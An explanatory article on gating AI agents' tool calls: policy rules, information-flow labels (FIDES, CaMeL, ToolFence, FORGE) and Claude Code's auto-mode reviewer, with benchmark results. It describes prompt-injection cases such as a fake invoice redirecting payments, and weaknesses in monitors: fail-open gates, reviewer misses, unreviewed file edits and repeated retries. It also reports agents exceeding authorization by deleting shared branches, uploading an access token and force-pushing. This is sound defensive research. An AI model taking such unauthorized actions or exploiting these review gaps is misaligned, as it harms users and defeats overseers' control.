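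Reddy and colleagues compared each rejected call with the benchmark's reference solution and counted the rejection as correct if the solution did not include that call.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Passenger number | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The cancellation gate accounted for almost all the gain. It was the only gate whose removal from a larger set of five reduced success. The baggage gate applied its rule just as consistently, but the rule was mostly wrong.

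The cancellation gate also worked against deception. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates solved it in all 16 trials, while those without them succeeded at most once in 16. The gate checks only the booking, so the customer's false claims don't affect its result. A payment gate could similarly compare an account with the supplier's record, regardless of the explanation on the invoice.

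After a gate blocked a wrong action, the agent didn't always find the right one. In another task, it kept triggering the same rejection and failed all five trials. The study tested the gates only on the tasks they were meant for, with no separate set of new tasks, and didn't test whether repeating the rules in the prompt would have helped as much. Part of the gain may come from the reasons the gates returned to the agent.

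Better models don't entirely remove the need for a gate. With gpt-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, and the gates still rejected at least one call in 43 of 250 trials. This result is less certain than the one for the smaller model because Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment.

The gates didn't help in τ²-bench's retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden requests. On eight tasks, successful trials fell from 40 of 64 to 37, a difference that could be due to chance. A mistake in one gate also blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. Developers who control the tool may find it simpler to put the rule there.

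### Turning a written policy into rules

Writing gates by hand takes time, and someone has to update them when the policy changes. NOMOS uses a language model to turn the policy into rules, but doesn't use the model once the agent is running. It splits the policy into clauses and has the model express them as rules five times, using a fixed list of conditions. It then checks the results against the descriptions of the available tools and keeps the rules that appear in most of the attempts.

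The checks found faults that would have kept 29 of the 79 proposed airline rules and 7 of the 53 proposed retail rules from working properly. After removing duplicates and rules with too few votes, NOMOS had ten rules for the airline and five for retail.

The model had mistakenly applied the requirement that customers confirm changes to eight airline tools that only look up or calculate information, so a customer would have had to approve a check of their flight's status. NOMOS corrected this by applying confirmation rules only to tools that change data. In retail, a proposed rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the lookup tools it needed for identification, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

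These checks find rules that don't fit the tools, but they can miss rules that misstate the policy. During development, Yu and colleagues also tried a telecom policy that told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule forbade payment requests when the bill was overdue. They found the error by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully.

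Yu and colleagues tested the finished rules with a 26-billion-parameter open model, running 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each. They measured violations with separate hand-written rules so that NOMOS wasn't evaluated against its own.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no gate | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calls that change data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
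| Calls that broke the policy | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Trials completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Trials completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

In the airline domain, the agent made far fewer changes with the gate, so the violation rate alone would be misleading. But the agent also completed more trials without a violation, so the lower rate isn't only due to inaction. The difference in overall completion isn't statistically significant in either domain.

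The size of the improvement depends partly on whether the policy is read as requiring a separate confirmation for each change, as the main figures assume. Missing confirmations caused most of the refusals. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the violation rate without a gate falls to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for retail. The airline result remains strong, but the retail gain in violation-free trials almost disappears.

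Of the 40 violations that remained in retail, 21 broke two parts of the policy that the compiled rules didn't cover. NOMOS had applied its rules as written, but it had no rule against, for example, sending a refund to the wrong card.

### When the gate has no clear answer

A gate can crash, lack information or receive a call that no rule covers. The four airline gates fail open, meaning that if a gate's code crashes, the framework records the error and runs the call anyway. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid blocking legitimate actions because of a bug, which is reasonable in an experiment about task success. With the mail assistant, a payment would go through if the gate crashed while looking up the account, so an attacker who could cause the crash could bypass the rule.

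Missing information can have different effects depending on how someone words the rule. Consider two rules for payments:

- "Refuse accounts reported for fraud" lets the payment through if the fraud report is missing.
- "Pay only accounts the owner has confirmed" refuses the payment if the confirmation is missing.

NOMOS prefers the latter form for confirmations and authorizations. It also records facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so the model can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the owner has agreed.

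Agentao rejects malformed calls and unknown tools, but it runs any other call that no rule matches unless the tool's description requires confirmation. If a developer forgets to mark `send_money` as requiring confirmation, Agentao could therefore run it at the stranger's request without asking. Docker's agent is more cautious and by default runs only read-only tools without asking.

By default, OpenClaw refuses a command that needs approval if it can't reach anyone to approve it. It also refuses commands if it can't read the stored policy. But commands on the owner's machine need no approval by default, so refusing when a check can't be completed helps only if the owner has turned one on.

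Nobody is available to approve tool calls during an unattended run, such as one that prepares a nightly report. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the host application decides beforehand which tools the run may use. If Agentao denies a necessary call, the run ends with an error that the scheduler can report, so the owner may not get the nightly report but knows that something went wrong.

### Permitted calls that still cause harm

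A gate that works correctly will treat every call it receives as its fixed rules specify, but those rules may not match what the owner wants. In the AgentDojo banking tests, NOMOS stopped every payment to the attacker's account. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, however, the agent made the unwanted payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed.

A stricter rule may stop attacks but also prevent the agent from completing many harmless tasks. Yu and colleagues replaced one ineffective rule with a broader one on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. Attacks succeeded through a tool call in 15 of 105 runs before the change and in none after it, but the agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

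Several permitted calls can also add up to something the owner would have refused. If the assistant may pay up to £500 without asking, ten invoices for £450 cost the owner £4,500. The gate can prevent this by keeping a running total. Let S be the amount it has already allowed today without asking. It then allows a new payment of amount a only if

S + a ≤ £500,

and asks about the rest. The gate would allow the first £450 invoice and ask about the second.

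Sequences of calls to different tools are harder to control. The owner may let the assistant read the company ledger and reply to suppliers. A stranger's email could then lead the assistant to look up the bank balance and include it in a reply, because the rules permit both calls. A rule against emailing anyone outside the company after reading the ledger would prevent this, but it would also stop the assistant from telling a supplier that its invoice has been paid. Someone would also have to anticipate that combination of calls before a stranger exploited it.

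## Gates that check where the data in a call came from

A rule that lets the assistant pay up to £500 without asking allows the stranger's £450 invoice just as it would allow one from Harlow, because an account number doesn't show who chose it.

Many attacks depend on this gap. AgentDojo's banking tests have nine attack goals, and Yu and colleagues found that for seven of them the gate needs to check only whether the user named the target of the call. A gate can do this if the framework records where each value came from and keeps that record attached as the agent uses the value, which security engineers call information-flow control. The lowest-trust rule described earlier is a simple form of it, and it restricts the agent much less when applied to each value in a call instead of the whole session.

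### Two labels for each value

Each value carries an integrity label, which records who could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, treat both as sets. Let O(v) be the origins of a value v, and R(v) its permitted readers. If x derives from v and w, then

O(x) = O(v) ∪ O(w) and R(x) = R(v) ∩ R(w).

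Combining values can therefore add origins and remove readers, but never the reverse.

The readers' label helps with the ledger problem from the end of the last section. Suppose only the owner and the bookkeeper may read the bank balance, but they and Harlow may all read the payment status of Harlow's invoices. The gate allows an email only if its recipient is in R(body). The assistant can tell Harlow that its invoice has been paid, but if the reply also contains the balance, R(body) is {owner, bookkeeper} and the gate stops the email.

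This protects the content of messages better than it protects information that someone can infer from them. If the assistant replies to Harlow only when the balance is above £10,000, the reply reveals something about the balance without containing it. Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee. Preventing them would mean forbidding almost all outward calls after the agent had read private data.

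### The recipient rule and its trace

Let P be the set of origins that may choose a payee, here {owner, supplier file}. For a call `send_money(r, a)`, let c be the decision to make the call. The gate allows the payment without asking if

O(c) ∪ O(r) ⊆ P and a ≤ £500,

and otherwise asks the owner.

The rule doesn't restrict where the amount comes from, because the owner may be happy to let an invoice set it as long as the money goes to Harlow and stays under the limit. Costa and colleagues make a similar distinction for messages, where the recipient must come from a trusted source but the text may draw on an untrusted web page.

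Suppose the owner types "pay Harlow's latest invoice", and the latest message under Harlow's name is the stranger's fake invoice for £450.

1. The decision to pay comes from the owner's request, so O(c) = {owner}.
2. The framework reads the email e and records O(e) = {email}. It doesn't need to know that the sender is an impostor.
3. A separate model extracts the account number r. Its output depends on the question, which came from the owner's request, and on the email, so O(r) = {owner, email}.
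4. The agent proposes `send_money(r, 450)`. The amount is under the limit, but O(r) contains "email", which isn't in P. The gate holds the call.

The framework can now show the owner a specific question: "Pay £450 to the account ending 4471? This number came from an email. Harlow's account on file ends in 9020." The owner can refuse, choose the account on file, or phone Harlow. If the agent had taken the number from the supplier file, O(r) would have been {owner, supplier file} and the payment would have gone through without a question.

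The trace works only because the email was not in the input of the model that decided to pay. Otherwise O(c) would also contain "email", and every payment would need approval, as under the lowest-trust rule. Much of the work on these gates is therefore about keeping untrusted text out of that model's input while still letting the agent use it.

### Planning before anything untrusted arrives

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models, an idea known as the Dual LLM pattern. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds labels and a gate to this design. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

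1. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program specifies which tools to call and how values pass between them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as an account number, the interpreter gives the text to a second model. This model has no tools and returns only the requested information.
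4. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable, with labels for its sources and permitted readers.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

The stranger's email can make the second model return the wrong account number, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing the program before the second model read the email. But the program already contains a payment, and without the policy check the interpreter would send it to whatever account the second model returned.

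Some requests are difficult to handle when the plan is fixed in advance. The planner can write a program for "Pay Harlow's latest invoice" but not for "deal with my inbox", because the right steps depend on what is in the inbox.

The interpreter also has to track every way one value can affect another. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python makes this hard. For example, an error can change which code runs next, and the error may depend on untrusted data. The paper recommends a simpler language designed for security, with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

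### Hiding untrusted values from the planner

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model can choose its next step after seeing the result of the last one. Whenever part of a tool's result would make the model's input less trusted, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, while trusted parts of the same result stay visible. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

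The planner sometimes has to know what a variable contains. Suppose the owner says, "If Harlow has sent a reminder, pay them at the account on file." FIDES can have an isolated model read the emails and answer yes or no, then show the planner the answer. A stranger can still influence the answer, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no and refuse untrusted free text. A fake reminder could make the assistant pay Harlow early, but it couldn't change the account.

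FIDES's planner can also read a variable in full, which lowers the trust of everything it does afterwards. CaMeL's planner cannot do this once it has written the program. FIDES is therefore more flexible, but a planner that reads a variable unnecessarily can lose access to tools it needs. In one AgentDojo task on Slack, the model requested a list of channels although the user had already named the right one, which needlessly lowered the trust of its input.

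Microsoft now includes FIDES in its Agent Framework, where labels spread through tool calls automatically and the policy check runs before any sensitive tool.

### A contract for each task

Both designs change how the agent handles data. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, leave the agent's loop mostly alone and instead write a contract for each task. An isolated model compiles the contract from the user's request and a list of vetted tool descriptions, before it could have seen any untrusted text. The contract specifies which tools the agent may use, how often, and where each argument may come from. An argument can have one of these bounds:

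- It must equal an exact value from the user's request or a trusted record.
- It must appear in a particular tool's output during the current session.
- The agent may choose it freely, if the argument isn't sensitive.

If the owner asks the assistant to pay £450 to a particular account, the contract permits one payment of that amount to that account. Ordinary code checks each proposed call against the contract. It refuses a payment to the stranger's account, and it also refuses a second copy of the correct payment because the contract permits only one.

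The bound on tool output helps with requests that name a document instead of an account, such as the bill-file task in which NOMOS refused a genuine payment. A ToolFence contract can require the recipient to come from that file, so a hostile email can't substitute another account. But the check would accept the stranger's account if the stranger had written the file. Similarly, a contract that accepts any account returned by `read_mail` wouldn't stop the fake invoice.

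If the first contract omits a step that the task turns out to need, ToolFence asks an isolated model whether to add it, and the agent has to propose the call again under the extended contract. Li and colleagues tested ToolFence with and without individual parts, using Llama-3.3-70B on Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark that includes attacks through an agent's memory. Without the checks on arguments, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the option to extend a contract, that share barely changed, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%.

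### Rules over the history of a run

Some policies depend on what has already happened. A company might let a coding agent publish its changes only after a security scan has covered the latest edits. Neither the arguments of the publishing call nor the labels on them show whether the scan took place.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, address this with FORGE, which they first released as PCAS. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with a link from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. Before a sensitive call runs, FORGE evaluates rules over this graph in Datalog, a logic language that originally served for database queries. A policy for the mail assistant might contain these rules:

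- Influenced(x) if FromOutside(x).
- Influenced(x) if DependsOn(x, y) and Influenced(y).
- Deny(a) if SendsOutside(a) and Influenced(a) and ContainsSecret(a).

The second rule applies repeatedly, so FORGE can follow the stranger's influence from an email to a summary, then to another agent, and then to a proposed reply. The last rule blocks the reply if it also contains secret information, but allows a reply that draws only on the email.

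One of FORGE's tests used a system of GPT-4.1 agents that look up drug labels. Each new agent session needed its own approval from a supervisor before looking anything up. With no gate, the agents made 40 unauthorized lookups in 15 trials. In another 15 trials, FORGE blocked 40 attempts, after which the agents obtained approval and tried again. The agents answered every question correctly with and without the gate. The gate added about 13% to the running time and 20% to the cost, mainly because of the repeated attempts.

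### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

AgentDojo allows the closest comparison of these designs. Each arrow in the table points from the result without the gate to the result with it.

| Gate | Tested by | Agent model | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 84.3% → 50.0% | |
| CaMeL | Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% | 12.95× |
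| ToolFence | Li and colleagues | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 1.63× |
| FORGE, FIDES's policy | Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% | 1.72× |
| FORGE, own policy | Palumbo and colleagues | GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% | 1.30× |

The completion figures for FIDES weight AgentDojo's four groups of tasks equally. Its attack figures are counts that exclude cases Costa and colleagues thought AgentDojo had scored wrongly. In the FORGE tests, every agent, including the one without a gate, received the user's request again after each batch of tool results. FORGE's rates include some attacks that AgentDojo scores as successful although FORGE blocked the calls. Without those attacks, the rates are 0.3% for FIDES's policy and 0.2% for FORGE's own.

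All the gates stop nearly every attack in this benchmark, so they differ mainly in how much useful work they prevent. The results are hard to compare because each developer's system does best in that developer's tests. FORGE's low figure for FIDES's policy also doesn't represent FIDES as a whole, because Palumbo and colleagues applied the policy to AgentDojo's ordinary agent, apparently without hidden variables. Costa and colleagues found a similarly low 41.9% when they gave an ordinary agent labels and policy checks.

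CaMeL reduces the share of tasks that agents complete, by an amount that depends on the model. In the original evaluation, cited by Yu and colleagues, agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL in its main configuration and 84% without it. Across six configurations, the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points. The 23-point loss in Li and colleagues' later test is within that range. In their test of running time on 200 AgentDojo cases, the average rose from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds because CaMeL repeatedly generates code.

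With FIDES, more of the drop in task completion comes from the model's difficulty with hidden variables than from refused calls. Hiding without policy checks lowered average completion from 84.3% to 60.6%, and adding the checks lowered it to 50.0%. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names or made needless calls. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, completed 68% of the travel tasks with FIDES, compared with GPT-4o's 41%. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably lose less to confusion, but they wouldn't reduce the number of legitimate calls that the policy forbids.

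The results also look weaker outside AgentDojo. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-max on ASB, MCPTox and AgentLAB. MCPTox puts the hostile text in tool descriptions. In AgentLAB, an attacker spreads an instruction across many records that the agent reads during a long task.

| Benchmark | No gate | CaMeL | ToolFence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ASB | 40.2% | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 12.3% | 6.1% |
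| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 35.2% | 29.4% |

The long attacks work partly by making a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task. For example, an attacker can add fraudulent options to the records, and the agent then treats those options as legitimate. ToolFence's reviewer may also approve an overly broad permission because the records make it seem necessary. So a zero on AgentDojo shows that a gate stops a particular kind of redirection, but it is much weaker evidence that the gate would stop an attacker who can prepare the whole environment.

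FORGE's evidence on company policies comes from τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark from the last section. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that the first version, PCAS, raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%. Yu and colleagues cite a rise in successful trials from 58% to 98%, but on only six selected tasks. The later test used all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, though Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks with the gate. Average running time rose by less than 7% and cost by less than 4%. These gains are much smaller than the early ones, but they are more credible estimates of what the gate adds to a strong model.

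### When the instructions are in a document

Sometimes the owner wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as updating the user's details or scheduling a payment. With FIDES, reading the file lowers the trust level of the planner's input, so the policy blocks the changes the user asked for. Costa and colleagues count these as intended failures.

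Such tasks are common in banking and Slack work, where the right sequence of calls depends on what the agent reads in 43.8% and 42.9% of tasks, compared with 5% for email and calendar work. Labels can't remove this conflict, because the user has let the document choose the action, which is also what an attacker wants. The owner can decide to trust a particular document, for example after confirming Harlow's new account by phone. But that decision depends on who wrote the document, and the label records only where it came from.

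A ToolFence contract can narrow the decision. If the owner says "pay the bill in this file", the contract can allow the recipient, but not the tool or the number of payments, to come from the file. The compiler can restrict much less if the owner says "do whatever this letter asks", since the tool also comes from the letter.

The user can also copy a bad value into the request. In Li and colleagues' test of how narrow a permission should be, ToolFence's full set of checks accepted 5 of 285 unauthorized calls. All five came from a task in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The origin check correctly traced the number to the user.

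### Wrong labels and mistaken policies

Someone has to assign the first labels. In the FIDES evaluation, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. This tests the gate clearly, but the labels were based on attacks already known. A company connecting its own tools has no list of the attacks it will face. If suppliers can edit their own entries through a web form and the framework still labels the supplier file as trusted, an account number entered by an impostor passes the recipient rule.

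Zhou and Zhang write that these systems depend on accurate labels and sound rules for releasing data, among other things. Michael and Roesner found that systems with security labels often let users label their own request but rarely let them label outside data or tools, so developers probably have to do most of the labeling.

The labels also depend on assumptions about which parts of the system can be trusted. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user, the planning model and the tools as trusted. The FIDES paper explicitly includes the tools' descriptions. CaMeL stopped every attack in AgentDojo but let some through on MCPTox, which may be because a planner that never reads the stranger's email can still read a hostile tool description.

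FORGE has an equivalent weakness because its graph can be wrong. It may block a harmless call if the graph records an influence that didn't exist, and its policy can't account for an influence the graph misses. Like any gate, FORGE also can't stop an action that bypasses it, such as a program opening its own network connection.

Correct labels don't help if the policy is wrong. FORGE can use a language model to translate written instructions into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues don't guarantee that the translation is correct and recommend checking it before use. One check looks for requirements that no rule covers, and another for rules that no requirement supports. Yu and colleagues' tests suggest that such checks would still be needed with a stronger model. When they used a frontier model to write the rules, 6 of its 91 proposals relied on an argument that the tool didn't have. In another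 test, a compiled rule was weaker than the sentence it came from and let an attack add a calendar entry.

ToolFence protects its compiler from hostile text, but the compiler can still misinterpret the request. Because ToolFence writes a new contract for each task, nobody can review the contracts in advance as they could a fixed policy. An error would affect only one task, but the owner might not discover it until the payment had gone out.

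### How many questions the owner gets

Under a strict policy, having users approve doubtful calls instead of refusing them means fewer lost tasks but more interruptions. Costa and colleagues tested a gate that refused calls, but their results give a rough idea of how often users would be interrupted. For an ordinary GPT-4o agent, adding labels and policy checks reduced the share of harmless banking tasks completed from 98.8% to 37.5%. With approval requests instead of refusals, users would probably have been interrupted in about six out of ten tasks. With FIDES, the checks reduced completion by only 12.5 percentage points, which suggests an interruption in about one task in eight.

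For the same reason, the recipient rule should produce fewer questions than a rule on the whole session. Suppose the assistant pays 20 invoices a week, 17 of them to accounts already on file. If every payment after the assistant reads mail triggers a question, the owner gets 20 questions. If the gate checks only where each recipient's account number came from, the owner gets three, each about a number that someone outside the company supplied.

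Prudentia, the system in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, builds on FIDES and tries to reduce the number of approvals further. It gives the planner the labels and the policy so that it can look for a plan that doesn't need approval. The mail assistant, for example, could look up Harlow's account in the supplier file before trying the one in the email. When the policy permits no way to do the task, Prudentia asks the user whether to override it. This is often the case with a new supplier, because the account number has to come from outside the first time.

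## Models that approve or block tool calls

A gate that checks origins requires approval for every new supplier, and fixed rules often can't determine what a long shell command will do. Some frameworks send such calls to an automatic reviewer, a second model that approves or blocks them. The reviewer can assess whether the instruction "tidy up the old files" covers deleting a folder, even if no rule addresses that case. But it can make mistakes, and it may approve a call once and block the same call another time.

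Anthropic and OpenAI have both published designs and error rates for the reviewers in their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic released its reviewer in March 2026 as a research preview called auto mode. *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents it as a safer alternative to turning off permission checks, though Anthropic still recommended running it in an isolated environment.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users were accepting 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, and the company worried that people stop reading prompts they see too often. It had also logged incidents in which its own agents took more initiative than the user wanted while trying to help, which it calls overeager behaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code project, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.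 Anthropic tuned the reviewer mainly for such cases and for honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource was a test copy.

### Calls that skip review

Claude Code doesn't send every call to the reviewer. In the March design, it handled calls in three tiers:

1. It ran tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, along with calls that matched the user's own allow rules.
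2. It ran edits to files inside the project folder. Developers can inspect these later through version control, and skipping review keeps routine coding fast.
3. It sent everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, new sub-agents and file changes outside the project.

A rule that allows every command starting with `python` would let the agent run any code without review. Auto mode therefore suspends rules that permit any shell command, any use of an interpreter such as Python, or any script run through a package manager. Narrow rules, such as one for a code formatter, still apply. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of rules to suspend is bound to be incomplete.

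Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that many of these rules covered whole interpreters. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff's Codex configurations allowed every command beginning with `python`.

### A fast stage and a reasoning stage

The reviewer has two stages, both of which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March. The fast stage outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it approves the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the reasoning stage reads the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. Most calls pass the fast stage, so Claude Code seldom has to wait for the slower one.

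Both stages judge the call by its likely effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should assess what the script does, not just the short command that starts it. This partly solves the problem that fixed rules have with shell commands.

The reviewer also checks whether the user authorized the action. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. For example, "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order. More than twenty default rules list what to block, such as sending internal data to outsiders or disabling logs. Users can add rules and exceptions and specify which outside services they trust.

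### Why the reviewer doesn't see tool results

In the March design, the reviewer's input contained only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed the results of those calls and everything the agent had written about them.

Hostile text usually enters through tool results. If the mail assistant used this design, the reviewer would see the owner's "deal with my inbox" and a proposed payment of £450 to an unfamiliar account, but not the stranger's email. The email could mislead the assistant, but its text couldn't sway the reviewer, who could still notice that the owner had never asked for a payment.

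Anthropic removed the agent's prose for a similar reason. To finish its task, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, which could mislead the reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, including the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions. A version given only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

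However, the reviewer can't check where a value came from. Suppose the owner types "pay whatever is due" and the assistant proposes paying an account the owner hasn't mentioned. The account number might come from the supplier file or from the stranger's email, but the reviewer sees the same call either way. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for resistance to injected text. The label-based gates in the previous section can distinguish the two payments, but they need a framework that tracks every value.

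A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning, but the agent still receives the text. An attacker therefore has to get past the probe, mislead the agent despite any warning, and produce a call that looks both safe and authorized to a reviewer that hasn't read the attack.

### Sub-agents and repeated blocks

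A sub-agent usually receives its delegated task as a user message, so a reviewer that sees only the sub-agent's conversation would treat the main agent's instruction as the user's authorization. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before delegating it, while the reviewer can still compare it with the user's request.

Claude Code reviews the sub-agent's complete list of actions again when the work comes back, in case something the sub-agent read misled it. If this review finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the results but still delivers them. The actions have already happened, so the warning can only protect what the main agent does next.

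After a blocked call, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer method rather than work around it. After 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If no user was present, the March version ended the process instead.

The limit matters because an agent can try several versions of the same action. If each version of a dangerous call had an independent 17% chance of approval (Anthropic's reported miss rate, discussed below), the chance that at least one would be approved is 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. Real attempts resemble one another, so the chance is probably lower, but it still rises with every attempt.

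### Published error rates

Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of actions. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through.

| | False positives, 10,000 real calls | False negatives, 52 real overeager actions | False negatives, 1,000 synthetic leaks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
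| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage runs only on calls that the fast stage would block, so it can remove blocks but not add them. It removes most of the mistaken blocks and some correct ones. With the fast stage alone, auto mode would interrupt about one in twelve harmless calls, which few users would tolerate.

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate the "honest number", but it is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. Even if the 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The synthetic leaks give a more precise figure for one kind of harm, though an artificial leak may be easier to recognize than a real overeager action.

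In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. A user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request, and the agent might do it with a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history. The request is related to the force-push but doesn't authorize it. The reviewer also sometimes treated an earlier approval as permission for a later, similar action. In the mail example, an owner who approved a payment to Harlow on Monday hasn't approved a payment to a different account on Thursday.

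Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. A reviewer that requires explicit consent for each step blocks much of what users want, since people rarely list the steps when they delegate a task.

### What the rates mean when danger is rare

Even a low false-positive rate produces many mistaken blocks if nearly all calls are harmless. As an illustration, suppose 10 of 10,000 calls are dangerous. Anthropic hasn't published the real proportion, and the calculation combines a false-positive rate from ordinary work with a false-negative rate from selected incidents.

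| | Dangerous calls stopped | Dangerous calls missed | Harmless calls blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast stage alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |

The complete reviewer stops about 8 of the 10 dangerous calls and blocks about 40 harmless ones. Let p be the share of calls that are dangerous, m the false-negative rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of blocks that are correct is then

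p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f].

With p = 0.001, m = 0.17 and f = 0.004, about 17% of blocks are correct. If 100 of the 10,000 calls were dangerous instead of 10, about two-thirds of blocks would be correct, even though the reviewer's error rates would be the same.

At a rate of 0.4% mistaken blocks per harmless call, the chance of at least one in a session of 100 harmless calls is 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. This is one reason to let the agent continue after a block. The agent can usually recover from a mistaken block with one retry, whereas ending the session each time would cut many long tasks short.

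The same arithmetic makes the number of blocks a poor measure of usefulness. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had a block in about 10% of its sessions, and Anthropic cites this as evidence that the reviewer "is doing real work". The reviewer may be useful, but at the published false-positive rate, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless calls would also have a block.

### AmPermBench and the unreviewed edits

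The first independent test of auto mode found a far higher miss rate. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 prompts covering four kinds of work on software infrastructure. Each prompt makes the user's goal clear but leaves open which targets it covers, how much the action could affect or how risky it is. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and Ji and colleagues compared auto mode's decision on each with a reference answer.

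Auto mode let through 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) never reached the reviewer because they were edits to files inside the project. Among the other 160, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

These percentages fit a total of about 142 dangerous actions. The reviewer stopped 27 and approved 64. The other 51 were file edits that it did not review, and they account for a little under half of the misses. Reviewing them would have helped only if the reviewer had judged them better than the rest.

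The gap was widest in tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files and records, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. When the usual command-line tool wasn't available, agents often edited the file that records the system's state instead. These edits skipped review, though a shell command with the same effect would have gone to the reviewer. The benchmark may exaggerate how often this happens, since a real workplace would normally have the tool installed, but any such edit would skip review there too.

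Ji and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 17% and AmPermBench's 81.0% are compatible because they measure different work. Anthropic tested 52 actions that somebody had already recognized as going too far. Every request in AmPermBench has unclear limits, and unclear consent caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined. For the same reason, the 31.9% false-positive rate is weak evidence about ordinary coding, where most calls are plainly harmless. A user who gives precise instructions should expect results closer to Anthropic's, while one who types "sort out the old deployments" should probably expect results closer to AmPermBench's.

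### Changes to auto mode since March

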